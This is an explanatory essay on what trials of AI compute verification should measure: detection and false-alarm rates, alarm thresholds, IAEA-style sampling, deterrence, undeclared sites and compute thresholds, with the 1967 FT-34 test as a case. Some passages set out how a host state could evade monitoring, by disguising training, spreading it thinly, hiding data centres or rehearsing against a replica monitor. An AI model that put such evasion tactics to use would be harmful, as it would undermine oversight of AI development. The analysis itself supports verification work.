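# What an AI verification trial should measure to establish readiness

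## What a verification trial is and what it can measure

An AI verification trial is a rehearsal of an inspection. One party runs computers and makes a statement about what they are doing, and a second party tries to check it. The organisers, who know whether the statement is true, record how often the second party is right and the burden the check places on everyone involved. States rehearsed inspections this way for nuclear and chemical weapons treaties long before anyone proposed a treaty on AI. AI verification trials are new, and the agreements they would support do not exist yet.

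Most proposals for such agreements start from the speed of AI development. The leading companies now use AI to help build the next generation of AI, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this could make AI advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. Amodei wants to slow development without stopping it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would go much further, with an agreement led by the United States and China to restrict the scale of AI training, because they think superintelligence built too early could end in human extinction. Training is the process that creates or changes a model. Inference, which runs a finished model to get answers, could continue, so people would keep the applications they already have.

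Chinese leaders have voiced related worries. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects such statements, including Xi Jinping's call that year to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

Sharing a worry does not make rivals trust each other, however. A state that trained AI in secret while its rival paused would gain a lead, and companies face the same temptation. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports experts' view that no developer can credibly slow down alone, because less cautious rivals would take over the position it gave up. Each party to a limit would therefore want to check that the others were complying.

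### Claims, hosts and verifiers

Verification requires a *claim*, a precise statement that evidence can support or contradict, such as "this cluster ran only inference last month". A cluster is a group of processors wired together to share work. The *host* is the state or company whose facility is being examined (technical papers call it the prover). The *verifier* checks the host's claims, using either on-site inspectors or instruments.

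In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that builds verification equipment, gives three example claims: that certain computers are running only inference, that the model on them is a particular one that has passed agreed tests, and that a training run is following agreed code and data. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, mainly distinguishes inference-only claims from claims that training has stayed within a limit, such as a maximum number of arithmetic operations. Lui thinks a training limit is arguably harder to check, but it would allow some training to continue.

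The wording of a claim also determines what a check leaves out. "This cluster ran only inference last month" covers one set of machines for one month, and a host could truthfully say it while training a forbidden model in another building. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) describes the basic way to cheat on nearly any limit as doing the prohibited work on computers that nobody is effectively monitoring. A trial at one declared site can measure how well a verifier checks that site, but not whether anyone would find the other building.

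### How a trial differs from a demonstration and from an inspection

In a laboratory demonstration, the people who built a method show that it can work on hardware and workloads they chose, and usually against tricks they thought a cheater might try. For example, in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the electric current that a GPU (the type of chip that does most AI work) drew under different workloads, and tested whether a statistical model could identify training, including training disguised in five ways. This is the right way to start testing a method, but when the same researcher designs both the disguises and the detector, a good score doesn't show how well the detector would work against an outsider determined to evade it.

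In a real inspection, by contrast, the host may be determined to cheat, and nobody tells the inspectors afterwards whether it did. If they report no violation, they cannot tell whether the host was honest or hid a violation well. Even a thousand real inspections would not by themselves yield a detection probability, because nobody could count the violations that the inspectors missed.

A verification trial combines the known answers of a laboratory test with as much of the realism of an actual inspection as possible. The organisers stage breaches, known as *seeded violations*, and mix them with honest runs. The inspectors do not know which runs are which, or how many breaches to expect. Ideally, the breaches are designed by a *red team*, meaning people commissioned to defeat the system and report how they fared. A trial is still less realistic than an actual inspection because everyone knows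 that no treaty depends on the outcome, and inspectors who suspect a planted breach will probably look harder than inspectors who have spent several uneventful years at the same site.

### The six quantities

Two of the things worth measuring describe the method's accuracy. *Detection probability* is the chance that the verifier finds a violation of a stated size and kind within a stated time. The *false-alarm rate* is how often, per check or per hour of monitoring, the method signals a violation when there is none.

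*Leakage* is the sensitive information that the verifier learns beyond what the parties agreed to reveal. Amodo says a host should be able to withhold model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training data, customer data, the test sets used to evaluate models, and unrelated details of the site. Leakage is hard to measure because a host cannot see what a verifier has inferred from data that looked harmless.

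*Burden* covers the staff time, lost computing time, disruption and expense that verification imposes on the host and the inspectors. The expense also deserves its own entry, *cost*, because somebody has to buy equipment before the first inspection, and because parties can compare two methods more easily in dollars than in hours of disruption. *Time to result* runs from the start of a violation, or of an inspection, to a finding that both sides can act on. Organisers have to say which starting point they mean. They also have to apply the end point strictly, since an instrument may react within seconds while the whole process takes weeks to produce a finding the accused host will accept.

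None of the six is of much use alone. A verifier could reach near-perfect detection at a declared site by switching the cluster off. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims expertise, judges that the technical tools are not ready to deploy and expects roughly this outcome from a treaty signed today. A pause on training would then probably mean closing data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to reopen. On this view, a method is useful if it keeps detection high while reducing the burden, and a trial that reported only detection would not show whether it does.

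### Counting catches and false alarms

The first two quantities come from a simple count. In a hypothetical trial of 240 runs, each lasting 30 days, the organisers seed concealed training in 40 runs, and the other 200 are honest.

| | Seeded violation | Honest run |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 36 | 4 |
| No alarm | 4 | 196 |
| Total | 40 | 200 |

The detection probability, from the left column, is 36 of 40, or 90%. The false-alarm rate, from the right column, is 4 of 200, or 2% per run. Each figure uses only its own column, so adding more honest runs would make the false-alarm estimate more precise but would not improve the detection estimate. With only 40 seeded violations, the 95% confidence interval for the detection probability is wide, from about 77% to 96%.

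Suppose that in 20 of the 40 seeded violations the red team used the whole cluster for its hidden training, and that in the other 20 it used a twentieth of the chips. The verifier caught all 20 of the large violations and 16 of the small ones. With the same verifier and instruments, the organisers would have reported a detection rate of 100% if they had seeded only large violations, and 80% if they had seeded only small ones. The overall rate of 90% therefore depends on both the verification method and the violations the organisers chose to seed.

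The detection rate also depends on the time allowed. If only 20 of the 36 alarms came in the first week, detection was 50% within seven days and 90% within thirty. Which figure matters depends on how much forbidden training a host could finish in a week. International nuclear inspectors already set their goals as an amount of material and a deadline.

Repeating a check increases both the chance of catching a violation and the number of false alarms. A daily check with only a 10% chance of noticing an ongoing violation has a 96% chance of noticing it at least once in 30 days (1 − 0.9³⁰), provided that each day's check is independent of the last. That is a big assumption, because a host whose disguise works one day will use it again the next. With a false alarm rate of 2% per check, daily checks produce about seven false alarms a year at every honest site. A host can therefore learn very little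 from a per-check rate without knowing how often the checks occur.

### The alarm threshold

Most instruments produce a score for how suspicious a run looks rather than a yes or no, so somebody has to decide how high the score must be to count as an alarm.

Say that honest runs score 0 on average and violations of a given size score 2, with the scores in each group spread around the average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap, so no threshold separates them cleanly:

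| Alarm when the score exceeds | Violations caught | Honest runs accused |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 84% | 16% |

A verifier who lowers the threshold catches more violations but also makes more false accusations. Only a better instrument or a larger violation widens the gap between scores with and without a violation. If the host's hidden training is large enough to score 4 on average, a threshold of 2 catches 98% of violations with the same 2.3% false accusation rate.

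A single pair of detection and false-alarm rates reflects the chosen threshold as well as the method, so organisers should report how both rates change across the whole range of thresholds. They should also fix the working threshold before the trial begins, because anyone who picks it afterwards, knowing the answers, can find the setting that happened to suit those particular runs. The choice of threshold is as much political as technical, because a missed violation harms the verifier's side and a false accusation harms the host. In an agreement between rivals, each state would be both verifier and host.

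### Why most alarms may be false

The invented trial contained one violation in every six runs, and 36 of its 40 alarms (90%) were correct. In actual use, the method's alarms would be much less reliable.

Suppose verifiers check 1,000 claims in a year and 10 are false. With 90% detection, they catch 9. With a 2% false-alarm rate, they also raise alarms over about 20 of the 990 honest claims, so about 20 of their 29 alarms accuse an honest host. If only one of the 1,000 claims is false, they can expect about 20 false alarms for a single real violation, and more than 95% of their alarms will be wrong.

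In general, if *p* is the share of claims that are false, *D* the detection probability and *F* the false-alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are correct is

*pD* / (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

When *p* is small, the result depends mainly on *F*. If *D* is 90%, the false-alarm rate must be below about 0.9% for at least half the alarms to be correct when one claim in a hundred is false, and below about 0.09% when one in a thousand is. Few trials could demonstrate the second figure. Organisers who see no false alarms in *n* honest runs can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below roughly 3/*n*, so they would need more than 3,000 honest runs without a false alarm.

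Even with this many false alarms, the absence of an alarm is still informative. In the one-in-a-hundred case, about 971 checks raise no alarm, and only one of those misses a violation. The verifier can also run a second check before treating an alarm as an accusation. If the second check is independent and has the same error rates, it confirms about 8 of the 9 real violations and fewer than one of the 20 false alarms, so about 95% of the confirmed alarms are correct. Requiring both checks to raise an alarm lowers the overall detection probability to 81%, delays the result and adds to the burden on the host. The gain also depends on the two checks failing for different reasons. If a maintenance job is indistinguishable from training on both instruments, the second check adds nothing. A trial therefore has to rehearse what happens after an alarm as well as the alarm itself.

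### Where things stood in late 2026

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development. It eventually had 1,386 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they did not use the word "verification". Amodo, which has a commercial interest in the matter, reads the request as one for verification technology. That reading is fair, since companies and countries will not hold back on the word of rivals they fear. At least one signatory, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, said separately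 that the world needs the capacity for "credible, verifiable international coordination".

In September, the United States and China agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). In November, at a summit in Shenzhen, they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). They also agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, though neither government has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). A verifier can't check a promise like this until someone turns it into a claim.

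That step is a main subject of *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November. The paper examines how governance goals can become concrete, checkable claims, and discusses three complementary ways of checking them, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. It acknowledges that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will need further research and testing.

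Some testing has begun on a small scale. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the organisers' recap, reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss how outsiders can gather trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them. Kimpson's measurements of GPU current followed in November. Amodo is building a pilot that repeats samples of declared work on a rack of Nvidia chips. The startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed in which a government-funded red team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures.

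## How nuclear safeguards set detection goals

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, has spent decades checking claims that states might have good reason to falsify. A state with civilian reactors promises that none of its uranium or plutonium will go into weapons, and inspectors check that the material is still where the state said it was. Removing declared material for weapons is called *diversion*. Catching every possible diversion would require inspectors to weigh every gram every day, so the agency plans inspections around four numbers: the amount of diverted material inspectors should be able to detect, the deadline for detecting it, the probability of detection and the tolerated rate of false alarms. Designers of an AI verification trial need the same four numbers before they decide how large the seeded violations should be and how long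 inspectors should have to find them.

### An amount and a deadline

The amount is the *significant quantity*, which the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines as roughly the amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out, allowing for losses in manufacture. The deadline is based on the *conversion time*, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb if it had already built the workshops and rehearsed the process. In the glossary's 2001 edition, the IAEA matched these times with *timeliness goals*, which are targets for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion. These goals also determine how often inspectors visit.

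| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unirradiated plutonium, uranium-233 or highly enriched uranium | 8 kg of plutonium or uranium-233; 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks as pure compounds | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium; thorium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 t of natural or 20 t of depleted uranium); 20 t of thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

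Materials in the first row can be used in a weapon almost directly. Used fuel needs chemical separation first, and the materials in the last row need enrichment or irradiation in a reactor.

These figures are partly policy choices. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against reading the significant quantity as the least material that would make a bomb. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kg for plutonium, while the IAEA uses 8 kg. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, has argued for cutting the plutonium and highly enriched uranium figures by a factor of about eight, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Cost is an argument against lower figures. Moore estimates that halving the plutonium figure would require the IAEA, which is chronically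 short of funds, to inspect about twice as often.

The detection deadline is also a compromise. By the agency's estimate, a state that diverted plutonium metal the day after an inspection could finish making bomb components about three weeks before the one-month deadline for detecting the diversion.

### Planned and measured performance

The 2001 edition lists standard detection probabilities of 90% ("high") and 20% ("low") for checks on material accounts. The 2022 edition adds a medium level of 50%. The agency set the false-alarm probability at 5% or less in 2001 and now gives 1% as a typical value.

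Planners choose all of these figures. For example, they set a 90% detection probability before a visit and calculate how many containers inspectors must check to reach it. The 90% is not a measured rate of past success, which real inspections cannot provide.

The agency can measure whether its inspectors did the planned work. In 2000, inspectors fully met the quantity goal at 88% of the 276 facilities holding direct-use material, the more dangerous kind, and the timeliness goals at 85%, according to figures that the American think tank FDD (2017) took from the agency's annual implementation report. The 88% is the share of facilities where inspectors completed the planned checks, not the chance that those checks would catch a diversion. A trial with seeded violations could measure the chance of detection.

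Since the early 2000s, the agency has tailored its plans to individual states. A target may now combine several of the numbers, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a stated period. An AI trial could set its targets in the same form.

### How many items to inspect

Suppose a store holds 1,000 sealed containers with 0.4 kg of plutonium in each. To divert 8 kg, the state has to empty 20 of them, perhaps refilling them with something that looks similar. The inspectors need to find only one of those 20 to expose the diversion. They choose containers at random and must decide how many to open.

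Call the number of containers *N*, the number falsified *d*, and the number inspected *n*. Any one container has a chance *n/N* of being in the sample, so it escapes with a chance of 1 − *n/N*. If the falsified containers escape independently of each other, the chance that all *d* escape is

(1 − *n/N*)^*d*.

The planners decide what chance of missing everything they can accept and call it *β*. A 90% detection probability means *β* = 0.1. Setting the expression equal to *β*, taking the *d*-th root of both sides and rearranging gives

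*n* = *N*(1 − *β*^(1/*d*)).

This is the formula in the IAEA's glossary, which rounds the result up to a whole number. It is an approximation because inspectors do not open the same container twice, so the escapes are not quite independent. The exact chance of missing everything is a product of *d* fractions, (*N* − *n*)/*N* × (*N* − *n* − 1)/(*N* − 1) and so on. Each fraction is slightly smaller than the one before it, so the true chance of a miss is a little below *β*. The formula therefore tends to require more inspections than necessary, which is better for a verifier than requiring too few.

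For the plutonium store it gives 109 containers, and the exact chance of missing all 20 dummies is then 9.7%. Nothing in the algebra depends on plutonium. If a host claims that its servers ran only inference, and some of them were training, the same formula gives the number of servers to check for a 90% chance of finding at least one:

| Servers at the site (*N*) | Servers training in secret (*d*) | Share of the site | Servers to check |
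|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 2% | about 109 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% | about 1,087 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 2% | about 115 |

A site ten times larger requires a sample about ten times larger if the violation stays at 20 servers, but nearly the same sample if the violation grows in proportion to the site. When the violation is a small share of the total, the sample needed for a 90% chance of detection is about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) divided by that share, whatever the site's size.

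The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not grow with the size of the store, and the computing needed to train a dangerous model does not grow with the size of the data centre. The same dangerous violation is therefore a smaller share of a larger site, and the verifier has to make more checks to find it. A trial that seeds violations at 2% of a cluster will not show this difference, because about a hundred checks suffice whether the cluster is small or enormous.

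The number of servers to check also depends on *β*. In the first row of the table, it is 12 for a 20% chance of detection, 35 for 50%, 109 for 90% and 206 for 99%.

### When the check itself misses

Real instruments sometimes miss a falsified item, and the discussion so far leaves out this possibility. The IAEA therefore separates the *selection probability*, the chance that a falsified item is in the sample, from the *identification probability*, the chance that the measurement then detects the falsification. It warns that a plan designed for 90% detection can achieve less once the identification probability is included.

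Let *q* be the identification probability. A falsified server is now both selected and recognised with probability *qn/N*, so the chance of missing all *d* becomes (1 − *qn/N*)^*d*, and the required sample is the old one divided by *q*:

*n* = *N*(1 − *β*^(1/*d*)) / *q*.

If 20 of 1,000 servers are falsified and the check recognises hidden training half the time, the verifier must inspect 218 servers for a 90% chance of detection. A verifier who assumed the check never missed would inspect only 109 and have about a 67% chance of detection.

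The correction assumes that the check succeeds or fails independently on each server, which is unrealistic if the host installs the same disguise on every machine. Suppose the disguise has a 50% chance of fooling the instrument, and that it works either on every server or on none. Checking 109 servers then gives a 45% chance of detection, and checking all 1,000 gives only 50%, because more sampling cannot make up for a check that fails the same way everywhere. A trial therefore has to test many different disguises, and testing one disguise on many servers is a poor substitute.

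The host can also choose how thinly to spread the violation. A plutonium thief could empty 20 containers or take a little from hundreds, and the IAEA divides its samples among cruder and finer measurements to cover both. Similarly, a data centre's host could train on 200 servers for a tenth of the time instead of on 20 servers all the time. Ten times as many servers would then be involved, but inspectors who checked each sampled server at one random moment would have only a one-in-ten chance of finding any given one of them training. By the formula, they would need to sample 115 servers instead of 109. The host gains almost nothing because the share of total server time spent on training is the same. It would gain a great deal if the smaller amount of training on each server were also harder for the instrument to recognise.

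The IAEA's 1% false-alarm figure applies to a statistical test on the material accounts, so trial designers who use it have to specify whether they mean 1% per server or 1% per inspection. At 1% per server, an inspection of 109 compliant servers has about a two-in-three chance of falsely flagging at least one.

### Why a modest chance of detection may deter

Whether a 20% chance of detection is too low depends on what the host stands to lose, and cryptographers have a model for this. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) studied parties who distrust one another but want to compute something jointly from their private data. Researchers had usually assumed either that dishonest parties follow the protocol's rules or that they may break any of them. Aumann and Lindell's *covert adversary* falls between the two. It will cheat if it expects to get away with it, but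 it does not want to be caught.

A protocol for such parties can leave cheating possible, provided that anyone who tries it has at least a fixed probability of being caught. Nargis and Hasan's *Covert Adaptive Adversary Model* calls this probability by its usual name, the *deterrence factor*. The paper notes that protocols built to this standard are significantly more efficient than those built to withstand an adversary who will try anything.

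Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from MIRI, carries the model over to treaties on AI. Cheating does not pay when

chance of being caught × penalty > gain.

At a 20% detection probability, the penalty has to be more than five times the gain. At 50% it has to be more than twice the gain, and at 90% only slightly more than the gain.

Repeated inspections also make detection more likely, because the cheat has to stay hidden at every one. Suppose the secret programme lasts ten months and inspectors check a fresh random sample of 12 servers each month, with a 20% chance of catching it each time. The chance of catching it at least once is then 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. This takes 120 checks in total, about as many as a single inspection needs for a 90% chance of detection. But spreading the checks out doesn't help the verifier if the forbidden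 training run takes only a week.

The inequality has three terms, and a verification trial can estimate only the first, the probability of detection. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, even perfect inspection will not deter a state whose gain from cheating is larger than the penalty. A state might judge its gain to be that large if it expects secret training to give it a decisive lead, especially if it doubts that anyone would punish it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists a lack of deterrence and enforcement among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. Detection would still be useful without deterrence because it would give the other parties time to respond, and the most important number would then be the deadline for detection.

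Cankaya adds a difficulty that the cryptographic model leaves out. A mismatch in the data may come from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. If the host can plausibly blame a malfunction, what matters is the probability of being both caught and held responsible. With a 50% chance of detection and a 40% chance of being held responsible once detected, the host faces a 20% risk. Cankaya expects that if every anomaly were treated as a violation, false positives would quickly cause the agreement to collapse.

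A host may also know its chance of being detected better than the verifier does. It can build a replica of the monitoring system, practise against it in private, and cheat only once it has found a reliable method. The IAEA expects better detection to increase deterrence but calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable".

### Sites that are not on the list

Random sampling requires a list to sample from. In nuclear safeguards, the operator supplies this list as an itemised inventory. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) proposes a similar inventory for data centres, which would cover chips, servers, memory, networking equipment and cooling systems. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now because it needs a central body with the power to demand the information.

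An inventory can be accurate about everything it lists but leave out a building. In the 1990s the IAEA was confronted with undeclared nuclear material and activities, at undeclared locations, in some of the states under its comprehensive agreements. Sampling the declared stores could not have found that material, whatever *β* the planners had chosen. The agency responded by checking whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. In 1997 it adopted a model for additional agreements under which states supply more information and give inspectors wider access.

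A good score at a declared AI site has limited value. A rational cheat takes the route on which it is least likely to be caught, so the detection probability of a whole regime is roughly that of its weakest part, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out. If inspectors have a 90% chance of finding secret training in a declared data centre and a 10% chance of finding a secret data centre, the host's chance of being caught is close to 10%. That chance could be higher if secret sites are so expensive that the host prefers a riskier but cheaper route. The calculation is also different if the host splits the work into small violations at many sites.

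The chance of finding a secret site depends on its size. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) measures size in H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip. Facilities nobody is trying to hide are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100s. If the host actively conceals its sites, hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s "cannot be ruled out". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) would put less effort into searching for secret sites and more into tracking chips from the few factories that make them. That would give the verifier a value of *N* that does not depend on what the host reports.

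### A significant quantity for computing

The sampling formula requires a value of *d*, which the IAEA calculates by dividing the significant quantity by the amount of material in each item. For AI, the natural candidate for the significant quantity is an amount of training computation. MIRI's draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and monitor those above 10²². MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days, or about 280,000 chip-hours, to reach the 10²⁴ limit. MIRI assumes the chips run at close to peak speed, so a real run would take longer.

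For example, a frontier cluster of 100,000 H100s in 12,500 servers supplies 9 million server-hours in a 30-day month, and a training run at the banned level needs about 35,000 of them, or 0.4%. If the verifier has a trustworthy record of every server-hour and can tell training from inference without error, then by the formula, checking only about 590 randomly chosen server-hours gives a 90% chance of detection, however the host spreads the work over the month.

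The record is essential, and the nuclear comparison is weaker here. Stolen plutonium stays missing until someone returns it, but a server can train a forbidden model overnight and be answering customers' questions by morning. The whole cluster could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in under three hours, and a hidden site of 10,000 chips could do it in 28 hours. Monthly visits would not catch either run in progress, so verifiers would have to sample logged work, as the recomputation pilots do.

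Scher and Thiergart describe a related approach, *compute accounting*, which resembles the IAEA's material balance. At a nuclear plant, inspectors add the material that came in to the opening stock, subtract what went out, and compare the result with the material on hand. At a data centre, the host would keep a register of what its chips did, and the verifier would confirm as much of it as possible. The host would then have to show that the remaining chip-hours were too few for a violation. At the 100,000-chip cluster, the host would have to account for all but 0.4% of the month's chip-hours. If crashes, restarts and maintenance left 1% unexplained, that would be enough for two banned runs. Large nuclear plants have the same problem, since a small percentage error on a large throughput can hide enough material for a bomb.

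MIRI says nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a dangerous system, and it set its threshold of 10²⁴ below current frontier models as a precaution. A commenter on MIRI's explanation pointed out that the European Union's AI Act has a threshold of 10²⁵ and a California law has one of 10²⁶. These laws serve different purposes, but the three thresholds span a factor of 100, compared with a factor of eight in the dispute over plutonium. Cankaya leaves open what scale of evasion would matter, and whether defeating a slowdown would take one secret run or several. Someone will have to decide what size of violation matters, but until then a trial can report detection for several sizes, so that its results still apply if the threshold changes.

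### Why the figure ages

The IAEA's figures for uranium date from its first glossary, in 1980, according to the physicist Ed Lyman, whom Moore quotes. They can remain in use because the physics of a bomb does not change, but the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls every year as developers find better algorithms and data.

How fast it falls is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that put the improvement at roughly 2 to 6 times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* offers a best guess of about 10 times, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. The highest of the main estimates, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, depends partly on subjective weights. The effect on a threshold of 10²⁴ is large at any of these rates:

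| Yearly fall in computation needed | Equivalent of a 10²⁴ run after one year | Server-hours to sample at the 100,000-chip cluster | Time until a 10²² run is equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²³ | about 1,770 | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | 10²³ | about 5,900 | 2 years |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²² | about 35,400 | 1.1 years |

The last column shows how long it would take before a training run too small for MIRI's monitoring could match one that is banned today. Lowering the threshold each year would in theory keep up with this trend, but a lower threshold means a larger sample and more sites large enough to matter. Barnett considers the end of the trend, when a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model and limits on computation would no longer work.

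The decline may be slower for a cheat working on a small scale. Epoch AI describes experiments in which the modern Transformer's advantage over an older design grew with the size of the run, from 6 times at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. If many improvements behave like that, estimates taken from the largest models overstate what a small hidden run would gain. This evidence is limited, because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of MIRI's threshold.

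MIRI's agreement would address the cause by restricting research into better algorithms and limiting monitored training runs to methods that existed before it took effect. Counting servers would not verify compliance with these restrictions, so they would need separate checks.

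## Accuracy and secrecy in the 1967 weapons-destruction test

The IAEA's detection probabilities are planning targets, but in 1967 the United States measured a detection probability directly by asking inspectors to tell real nuclear weapons from fakes. It kept a separate record of the secrets they saw during the test.

At disarmament talks, the United States had offered to move 60,000 kg of weapons-grade uranium-235 to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union moved 40,000 kg. Each country would get the material by destroying weapons while the other's inspectors watched. Before letting Soviet inspectors into their weapons plants, American officials wanted to know whether inspectors could tell that the weapons were real, and how much they would learn about weapon design. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the Department of Defense ran Field Test FT-34 to find out. The test was part of Project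 Cloud Gap, which began in 1963 and tested whether arms-control measures were technically feasible, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Project CLOUD GAP*. The fullest summary is the agency's declassified final report, *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969).

### How the test worked

No single American plant carried out every step of destroying a weapon, so the test used four. Pantex in Texas dismantled the weapons and burned their explosives. Rocky Flats in Colorado recovered and analysed the plutonium, Y-12 in Tennessee did the same for the uranium, and Paducah in Kentucky disposed of most of what was left. Field operations ran from 21 June to 20 October. Including planning and analysis, the test took 43 person-years.

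The 26 inspectors were military officers with some background in nuclear weapons or chemistry and ten days of training. They formed two groups of 13, each with a chief inspector, two teams of two and two teams of four. The organisers presented 72 objects in four identical batches of 18, each containing ten real weapons due for retirement and eight fakes.

The test used four kinds of fake, graded by how hard they were to detect, and all contained some uranium or plutonium. The easiest was a practice bomb with a ball of plutonium inside, which an inspector given a Geiger counter and an open access door should have recognised as fake. The second was a conventional artillery shell with a uranium bar in it, meant to fool everyone except inspectors with a gamma-ray spectrometer, an instrument that identifies radioactive materials by the energy of their radiation. The third was a training bomb with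 a uranium cylinder bolted inside, which X-rays should have exposed. The organisers expected the hardest, a dummy warhead from a Hawk anti-aircraft missile, to pass every check. Inspectors had to call an object real unless they could give a reason for calling it fake.

Classification specialists from the Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the plants, attended every inspection to score disclosures. They listed each classified fact that the inspectors could have seen, whether or not anyone noticed it. According to the Commission's staff memo *Project Cloud Gap* (1967), this took about 28 staff-months, or roughly a twentieth of the total effort. The organisers screened off unrelated work at the plants but did nothing to hide secrets in the weapons and equipment used for the test, because they wanted to learn how much an unprepared plant would reveal.

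### What each level of access bought

Inspectors examined the weapons at four levels of access, each of which added something to the level below:

| Access | What inspectors could do | Fakes caught | Real weapons called fake | All calls correct | Classified items exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Look at, measure and weigh the closed weapon | 3% | 15% | 48% | 34 |
| A2 | Look through access doors, use Geiger counters | 40% | 10% | 68% | 41 |
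| A3 | Take photographs, use neutron and gamma-ray detectors | 53% | 8% | 75% | 60 |
| A4 | Study X-ray plates | 62% | 5% | 80% | 112 |

At the lowest level of access, inspectors judged 48% of objects correctly. They would have scored 56% by calling every object real, because ten of every 18 were. Inspectors at this level could examine only the outside of the weapon. They called real weapons fake more often than they correctly identified fakes, and the agency concluded that many of these judgments were mostly guesses. Teams of four averaged 73% correct and teams of two 63%, but the agency judged team size unimportant compared with access.

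The last column covers the whole visit, including plant tours and laboratory work. The weapon inspections alone exposed 2, 4, 6 and 58 items at the four levels, and these numbers are fairer to compare with accuracy. Opening the doors and allowing Geiger counters raised the share of fakes caught by 37 percentage points and exposed two more items. Cameras and better detectors added 13 points and exposed another two. X-rays added only 9 points and exposed 52 more. The agency found little difference in accuracy between A3 and A4, so the 9 points may be partly chance. The commission's staff took a similar view of X-rays, which had revealed a great deal about weapon design without assuring anyone that the weapons were real.

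The most useful result of FT-34 is the curve of accuracy against secrets exposed, with one point for each level of access. It shows how much more the host must expose for the next improvement in accuracy. It also allows a fair comparison between two inspection methods, since the better one catches more violations for the same exposure. X-rays would have looked like the best choice if only the 80% had been reported, and indefensible if only the 112 items had been.

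The curve does not show which point to choose. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2010) reviewed four decades of such work and found that no exercise had explored where the information inspectors demand matches what the host is willing to supply.

A host can also reduce exposure without reducing inspectors' access. Of the 34 items exposed at the lowest access level, 21 came from the plant tours, where shipping containers and tools made to fit particular parts revealed the parts' dimensions. The agency estimated that a purpose-built plant with universal tools and masked weapon surfaces would cut the total from 34 items to 1 at A1 and from 60 to 5 at A3. A3 inspectors would still get 75% of calls right if the changes did not affect accuracy. At A4 the total would fall only from 112 to 59, because the new plant would not change what inspectors could see in X-rays.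 Nobody built the plant, so these estimates were not tested.

### Checks in the host's laboratory

The inspectors did much worse when they analysed uranium and plutonium in laboratories that the host controlled. Technicians secretly swapped materials, doctored balances and adjusted instruments by remote control, usually to make uranium samples look about 2% richer than they were. They falsified 187 laboratory operations, and the inspectors caught seven, or 4%.

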